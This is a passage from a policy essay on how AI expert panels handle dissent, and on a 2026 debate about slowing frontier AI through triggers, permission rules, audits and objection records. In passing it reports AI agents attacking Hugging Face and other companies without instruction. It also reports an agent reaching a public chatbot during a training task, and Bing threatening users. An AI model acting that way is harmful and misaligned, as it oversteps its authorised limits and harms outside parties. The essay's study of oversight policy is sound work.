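2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support it. With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 votes, however many members take part.
3. The panel sends the alert, with its reasons, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process it. It can ask for more information, in which case the two weeks do not start until the information arrives.
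5. The AI Office then either closes the alert or decides to use its powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting changes. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The regulation does not mention dissent. If 31 members support an alert and 29 oppose it, the panel does not have to report the count or the opponents' reasons. If only 30 support it, there is no alert, and those 30 have no way under the regulation to send a warning of their own. The AI Office also does not have to explain under the regulation why it has closed an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information. A court might still require an explanation, as the court in *Pfizer* did when ministers rejected a committee's opinion, although an alert is not quite the same as an opinion.

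A minority has two weaker powers. One third of the members, or 20, can authorise the colleague leading a task to ask the Commission to obtain information from an AI company, though the AI Office can refuse the request. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outside parties. The chair can refuse, but if the hearing takes place, the panel must publish its conclusions.

Only the member leading the task and two contributors may see the documents that the company provides in response to the information request. If an alert depended on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 votes would have to come from people who had not seen them. By Goldman's reasoning, those votes would probably add little evidence.

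A simple majority also seems too demanding for a warning that may lead only to an investigation. Suppose an investigation costs €1 million and has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of €1 billion if the danger is real. It is worth doing if the probability of danger is above 0.2%. Members can vote for an alert if they have reason to suspect a risk, even if they think disaster is unlikely, but half the panel may still want stronger evidence. The Commission chose a majority because an alert can have serious consequences for a company. That is a fair reason for full alerts, but 20 members could be allowed to send a lesser warning, clearly labelled as a minority view. This would cause more false alarms, and the AI Office might begin to ignore the warnings.

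The panel could still improve the procedure by using its own rules, which it must adopt and publish, to require that every alert include the vote count and the opponents' reasons. Those rules must also cover voting "through silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects. This saves time but makes agreement hard to distinguish from inattention. President Ford's request for objections to the swine flu programme had the same problem.

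| | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the outcome | The members, by "broad consensus" | The chair | More than half of the members |
| Founding rule on dissent | None | Advisers could add a footnote or appendix | None |
| What a government learns about the minority | Members may not accept every point | Arguments on each side, without numbers | Nothing, unless the panel chooses to tell it |

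### The case for printing minority views

The philosopher Haixin Dang argues that when scientists have not reached a consensus, they should publish a minority report alongside the majority's. A majority report alone shows the public which view has more support, but it can hide conflicts in the evidence and reasoning behind that view. Dang takes the US Supreme Court as a model. Its justices publish dissents, and a justice who agrees with the result for different reasons can publish a separate opinion explaining them. Scientific panels seldom publish such opinions, although they would have helped in the earlier example of thirteen experts who rejected a project 9 to 4 for three unrelated reasons.

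Unlike a scientific panel's conclusion, a Supreme Court ruling is law even if four of the nine judges dissent. A dissent on a panel can therefore weaken the conclusion as well as explain it. This is mostly an advantage for a decision-maker, because a conclusion that nearly half the experts reject should carry less weight.

The political scientists Alfred Moore and Michael MacKenzie argued during the COVID-19 pandemic that open disagreement among experts makes scientific advice harder to politicise. If advisers present a single view, a minister can claim to be following the science and avoid responsibility for the value judgements in a policy, but the minister has to explain the choice when the public can see that experts disagree. Roosevelt had to explain his choice in 1906, when both Panama reports went to Congress.

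But open disagreement also lets a minister choose the most convenient expert. Mbeki's government cited the lack of consensus about AIDS while it withheld a drug that worked. Moore and MacKenzie are probably right that disagreement makes it harder for ministers to use experts as cover for their decisions, but it prevents bad decisions only if someone can demand the reasons for them.

Another proposal is for experts to report the spread of opinion in their field as well as their own views. The seismic committee asked for something similar when it told its experts to estimate what the whole informed community believed. Suppose two panels each give an average estimate of 50% for the chance of a severe loss of control. Every member of the first panel says 50%, while half the members of the second say 10% and half say 90%. The members of the second panel must have very different evidence or assumptions,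 so a government should ask them what they disagree about before it acts. The first panel might have little more to tell it. The IPCC's standard terms for uncertainty alone would not show this difference.

A panel that reports the spread of opinion in a field has to decide who belongs to that field. Machine-learning researchers might answer questions about loss of control differently from computer security specialists or economists, and none of these groups is an expert on every part of the question. A panel could publish each group's results separately. Asking experts to guess their colleagues' views would take less work than a survey, but those who mostly talk to people who agree with them will probably guess badly.

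Written dissents would also let governments check individual members' forecasts later. Many disputes about AI concern what systems will be able to do within a few years. If a panel had recorded in 2026 which members expected agents to complete week-long tasks by 2028, a government could see whose forecasts were right and use that when it next needed advice. It couldn't compare members this way from a consensus report, which attributes the same forecasts to all of them.

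### Fringe views, capture and lost authority

Critics usually worry that minority reports give fringe views too much prominence. This can be a serious problem, as it was with South Africa's AIDS panel, whose report gave both sides equal standing. The remedy is to print how many panel members support the dissent and, where possible, how many people in the field do. The panel could also require dissenters to identify the claim they reject and the evidence against it, and let the majority reply. The World Trade Organization's test, which requires rigorous work from a qualified source, would exclude most cranks without excluding experts just for being in the minority.

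No test would get every case right. A panel may exclude a dissenter who is right, as Barry Marshall was about the cause of stomach ulcers, if it applies the test too strictly, or print nonsense if it applies the test too loosely. Printing nonsense is usually the less harmful mistake if the majority's reply appears beside it, but many people will read only a headline about divided scientists. For a question as settled as the cause of AIDS, a panel could reasonably put the dissent in an appendix.

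Capture is harder to prevent. A member with ties to an AI company could, acting alone, use a minority report to create doubt about a real danger. But that member can already do harm under a consensus rule by refusing to agree until the others weaken a sentence, and readers can't see that influence. A signed dissent with the author's interests printed beside it is easier to discount, and the majority has less reason to weaken its own text when the objector can publish separately. This works only if declarations of interest are public, as they are at the EU panel.

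A panel that publishes its disagreements may lose some authority at first, especially if rival bodies continue to publish reports that show none. The right to dissent could also tempt members to give up on a difficult discussion too early, so a panel might allow dissents only after a serious attempt to agree. But readers learn little from a consensus if the panel would announce one even when its members disagreed. For a reader who initially gives the panel's conclusion a 50% chance of being right, an announced consensus raises that chance only to about 51% if the panel announces one 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. If the panel announces a consensus only when its members agree, and this happens 60% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, the announcement raises the chance to 75%.

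## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

None of the three international AI panels has published a vote on whether governments should slow frontier AI. A government facing that decision in late 2026 had petitions, essays and surveys instead of majority and minority reports, and the people behind them were often answering different questions.

### Who wants what

In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the commentator Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing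 progress. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories' comments show that they supported that request despite holding different views on a slowdown. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any attempt to stop AI development.

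Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter. In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should already be improving their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them, but he now believed that one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the risk.

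*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, still opposes a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The same day, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), they want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, and those limits could rise as safeguards improve.

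Others think these proposals are much too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the July letter played down the danger. He said experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2% to 20% or more than 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if experts gave such estimates of its collapse. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that an earlier letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence had over 50,000 signatories.

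The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that progress can be so fast. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he and Cotra discuss his argument that developers must test products such as self-driving cars in the real world and wait for them to fail before improving them. The argument is good for cars but weaker for AI research, because a model can test much of that work on a computer.

Some members of the UN's AI panel objected to how people were talking about the danger of AI. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, had said that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as replying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair, wanted people to distinguish what scientists know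 from what they can plausibly extrapolate. Barral's and Bengio's remarks were about language and evidence, so someone could agree with them and still want a slowdown.

President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". But the US government had already delayed particular models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another model after officials judged its capabilities similar.

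Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes one professor who expects Trump to veto any AI law and another who thinks some Republicans may now support one. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI had already called the summer's incidents a "warning shot".

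### Why signatures do not reveal a majority

The July letter comes closest to a headcount of the people who build frontier AI. Zvi reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
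| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

A 4% signature rate could mean that nearly everyone agreed but few bothered to sign, or that 40% agreed and one in ten of them signed. The employee totals presumably include many people who don't work on the models, and Zvi thought that prominent researchers were much more likely to sign. Unlike the 1,224 signatures, a random sample of 400 employees who all answered the same question would measure support to within about five percentage points.

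The signatures are not independent either. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. Some of his employees may have signed because he did, and by Goldman's reasoning their signatures would add no evidence. The companies may also gain from rules that restrain their rivals, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay.

These interests don't show that the warnings are marketing. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the claim that they are marketing "demonstrably false" because concern about extinction is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He is right that the companies did not invent the fear, though they may still choose proposals that suit them.

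The companies' sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their essays. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model from November to January. But a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, notes that both companies continued to release frontier models, including two new ones from Anthropic in November. The companies have therefore accepted some delay, but apparently not enough to lose their competitive position.

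### What a survey of experts asked

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks for the next five years, first assuming that organisations and governments continued their existing practices and then that they adopted "pragmatic mitigations".

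With existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance, the highest of the figures published for the most severe risks. They gave competition between developers, the risk closest to the argument for a slowdown, a 16.6% chance. Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations.

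A government should be careful with these percentages because the study counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a million deaths are a hundred times as bad as the financial threshold. The botnet that Amodei fears would qualify even if it killed no one. Saeri and colleagues also mention an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is compatible with the 21.5% because extinction is a much narrower outcome.

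The 21.5% is also a mean, so the panel could have mostly agreed or been sharply divided. The confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows the uncertainty about the mean, not the range of the experts' opinions. Because the experts read one another's reasons between rounds, their final answers provide less evidence than 272 independent judgements would.

None of these figures measures support for a slowdown. The Delphi experts rated how severe the risks were, who was exposed and who should deal with them, and they gave developers and governments the most responsibility. An expert could accept a 20% risk but oppose a slowdown because it would help a less careful rival, or think powerful AI is decades away and still want governments to prepare now.

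### Facts, forecasts and values in the dispute

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out what kind of disagreement this is. They used several language models to extract the arguments that guests had made on Lex Fridman's podcast, then classified each premise as being about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. Of the 209 conclusions they found about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, the two contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs.

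The speakers rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* similarly traces most sincere disputes about AI policy to different expectations about how fast AI will progress.

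The guests were not a sample of experts, and the study analysed what they said, which may differ from what persuaded them. Values may also matter more than the results suggest, because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. A slowdown also raises questions of value that a debate about extinction does not, such as whether today's patients should wait longer for a cure so that everyone is safer.

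Still, if the dispute is mainly about forecasts and causes, some of it can be tested. Amodei gave a timeframe of 6 to 12 months for his botnet warning, so by September 2027 there should be good evidence of whether AI agents can do what he feared. But even a correct forecast would not show that a slowdown is the right response.

### An illustrative threshold for a one-year slowdown

The action threshold, the harm a precaution causes divided by the harm it would prevent, can show which disagreements matter most. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a one-year slowdown delays medical advances that would have saved 100,000 lives. It also costs the economy $300 billion, equivalent to 30,000 lives at $10 million each. Rivals gain ground, which adds two percentage points to the chance of a separate disaster that kills a million people, or 20,000 deaths on average. The total harm is equivalent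 to 150,000 lives.

If q is the probability of a catastrophe without the slowdown, N the number of people it would kill and f the share of that risk the slowdown removes, the slowdown is worthwhile when

q > 150,000 / (fN).

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Threshold if the slowdown removes a fifth of the risk | Threshold if it removes a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 75% | Never worthwhile |
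| 100 million | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 8 billion | 0.009% | 0.09% |

The size of the possible catastrophe matters far more to this decision than the exact harm from delay. Someone who thinks the worst plausible outcome is a million deaths should usually reject the slowdown, even using the Delphi panel's figure of 21.5%. But a 3% chance of extinction would justify the slowdown even if slowing down removed only 1/1,600 of that risk.

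A government should be suspicious of that second result, because almost any precaution appears worthwhile when the stakes are so large. The same arithmetic can also count against a slowdown. If a slowdown gave a less careful rival the lead, and this raised the chance of extinction by only 0.002 percentage points, the expected loss would be about 160,000 lives, more than all the other losses combined. For anyone who takes extinction seriously, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether a slowdown would lower that risk or raise it.

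Rivals matter in less extreme cases too. If their gains raised the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, and that disaster killed 100 million people instead of one million, the total expected loss would rise to 2.13 million lives and the threshold in the table would rise from 0.75% to about 11%. This is a good reason to seek an agreement with China and to prefer measures that improve safety without giving up much of a lead.

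Justifying the July letter's request requires much weaker assumptions. Suppose it costs $1 billion to develop ways of verifying and enforcing a slowdown, and there is a one in ten chance that governments will need them. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the tools would save more than $10 billion when needed. This calculation leaves out the risk, raised by some opponents, that governments would use the tools to control AI permanently. A government can reduce that risk by deciding in advance who may use the tools and when their use must end.

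### Whether to wait for stronger evidence

Many people who oppose early restrictions want AI policy to rest on observed harm. In 2024, members of Congress from California opposed a state AI safety bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor said that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence were not meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. A strict rule based on a mistaken forecast could deprive people of useful products for years, because laws are hard to repeal.

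*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report explaining why. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a system can work well for a long time before it fails disastrously, as the space shuttle did. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

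That history is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but it doesn't make every such request dishonest. Casper and colleagues point out that one article calling for evidence-based policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry ties they did not disclose in it. By the same standard, readers have reason to be wary when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic propose rules for their own industry.

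The two camps agree more about what to do next than about how great the danger is. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that restrict what companies build from rules that require them to produce information, and they list 15 regulatory goals of the second kind. The article they criticise also supported a registry, testing and incident reporting, though it did not say what regulators should do about these measures. It reserved its high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". A duty to report serious incidents commits a government to very little, so even a sceptic has reason to support it.

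The events of 2026 weakened the case for waiting, because AI agents attacked real companies without being instructed to, so governments no longer have to rely on hypothetical examples of loss of control. It is still a forecast that minor attacks could lead to a catastrophe, and demanding better evidence for that forecast remains reasonable. But laws take time to pass, so a government that starts drafting only when the evidence is conclusive may act too late.

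### Triggers, permission and audits

A government can fix a trigger in advance, so that a slowdown begins only if AI reaches a specified level. *Coordinated Pausing* describes one version:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers pause similar work.
4. The developer investigates the problem during the pause.

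Triggers suit a dispute about forecasts because the two sides don't have to agree on what will happen. A sceptic who expects no model to reach the trigger should expect the rule never to take effect. However, the plan probably needs a government's approval, because rival companies could break competition law by agreeing among themselves to stop work.

It also needs a good measure. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

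exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published results, and OpenAI's proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits. A company could therefore pass a dangerous threshold without triggering a pause.

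Staged permission gives a regulator more control. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both a model's release and its use inside the company, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. He also wants to require companies to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, while Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14 days.

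If each generation of models takes 120 days to build and work on the next cannot start during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow progress by about 10% and a 90-day wait by about 43%. Both figures are upper estimates, because staff could continue working with older models during the wait. Requiring permission also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the shuttle managers should have done before Challenger's launch. The main danger is that a regulator who is blamed for disasters but not for delayed cures will refuse permission too often.

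Of the options, outside audits slow development least, and they help the others work. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October with access similar to that of employees. They can check whether the company keeps its promises, but there is only about one researcher for every 900 employees. An audit also can't stop a release unless someone has the power to act on its findings.

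Payment by results, which Congress used for the Mississippi jetties, would not work here, because no company could refund the losses from a catastrophe. If a government had to choose today, it would be sensible to require audits and incident reports immediately, agree on triggers while the sides still disagree about whether AI will reach them, and require permission only for the most capable models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that starting with domestic rules may be good. That seems right for audits, which do little to help rivals, but the case for a long compulsory slowdown is much stronger if China accepts one too.

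### Disagreement inside AI companies

A developer's own staff are usually best placed to judge an unreleased model, but outsiders hear little of what they say. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an intense debate inside OpenAI about how fast to proceed. Pachocki wrote publicly that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", but few employees are senior enough to publish such a criticism and keep their jobs.

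OpenAI's September pause is an example. The company said it had stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security, despite the competitive disadvantage. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of safety incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task. Outsiders could learn from this that OpenAI had safety problems and that its managers would accept a delay to work on them.

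Outsiders could not learn whether the managers agreed at once or only after a long argument, how many people objected, or whether anyone had raised the same concern about an earlier model. If a company prepares ten models, its staff seriously object to four, and it shelves one of those four, the public sees nine releases and cannot tell which three were disputed. A pause in training also does not prove that a company has stopped using its existing models, which matters if the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research.

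A government could require developers to record such dissent and answer it before release, much as NASA does before a flight. Any employee who had worked on a model or its tests could file an objection, and a named executive would have to reply in writing. The regulator and any embedded evaluators would receive both the objection and the reply. To protect trade secrets, the public might see only the number of objections, their general subject and whether the company had made changes. This requirement should also apply before a company uses a powerful new model in its own research.

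Employees who object would need protection. Almost a quarter of the July letter's early signatories withheld their names (267 of the first 1,134 in akrolsmir's copy of the signatures, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), even though the letter made a mild request that two of their employers supported. An engineer objecting to a particular release would have more to fear, so the regulator should accept objections directly from employees and keep their names confidential.

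A written record of objections and replies would be a small burden compared with a slowdown, and it would let a regulator compare earlier warnings with what later happened. Executives might answer every objection with a standard paragraph, and some employees would file weak objections. But if OpenAI had kept such a record before its September pause, a regulator could have seen whether the incidents changed the managers' minds or only confirmed what their staff had been telling them.
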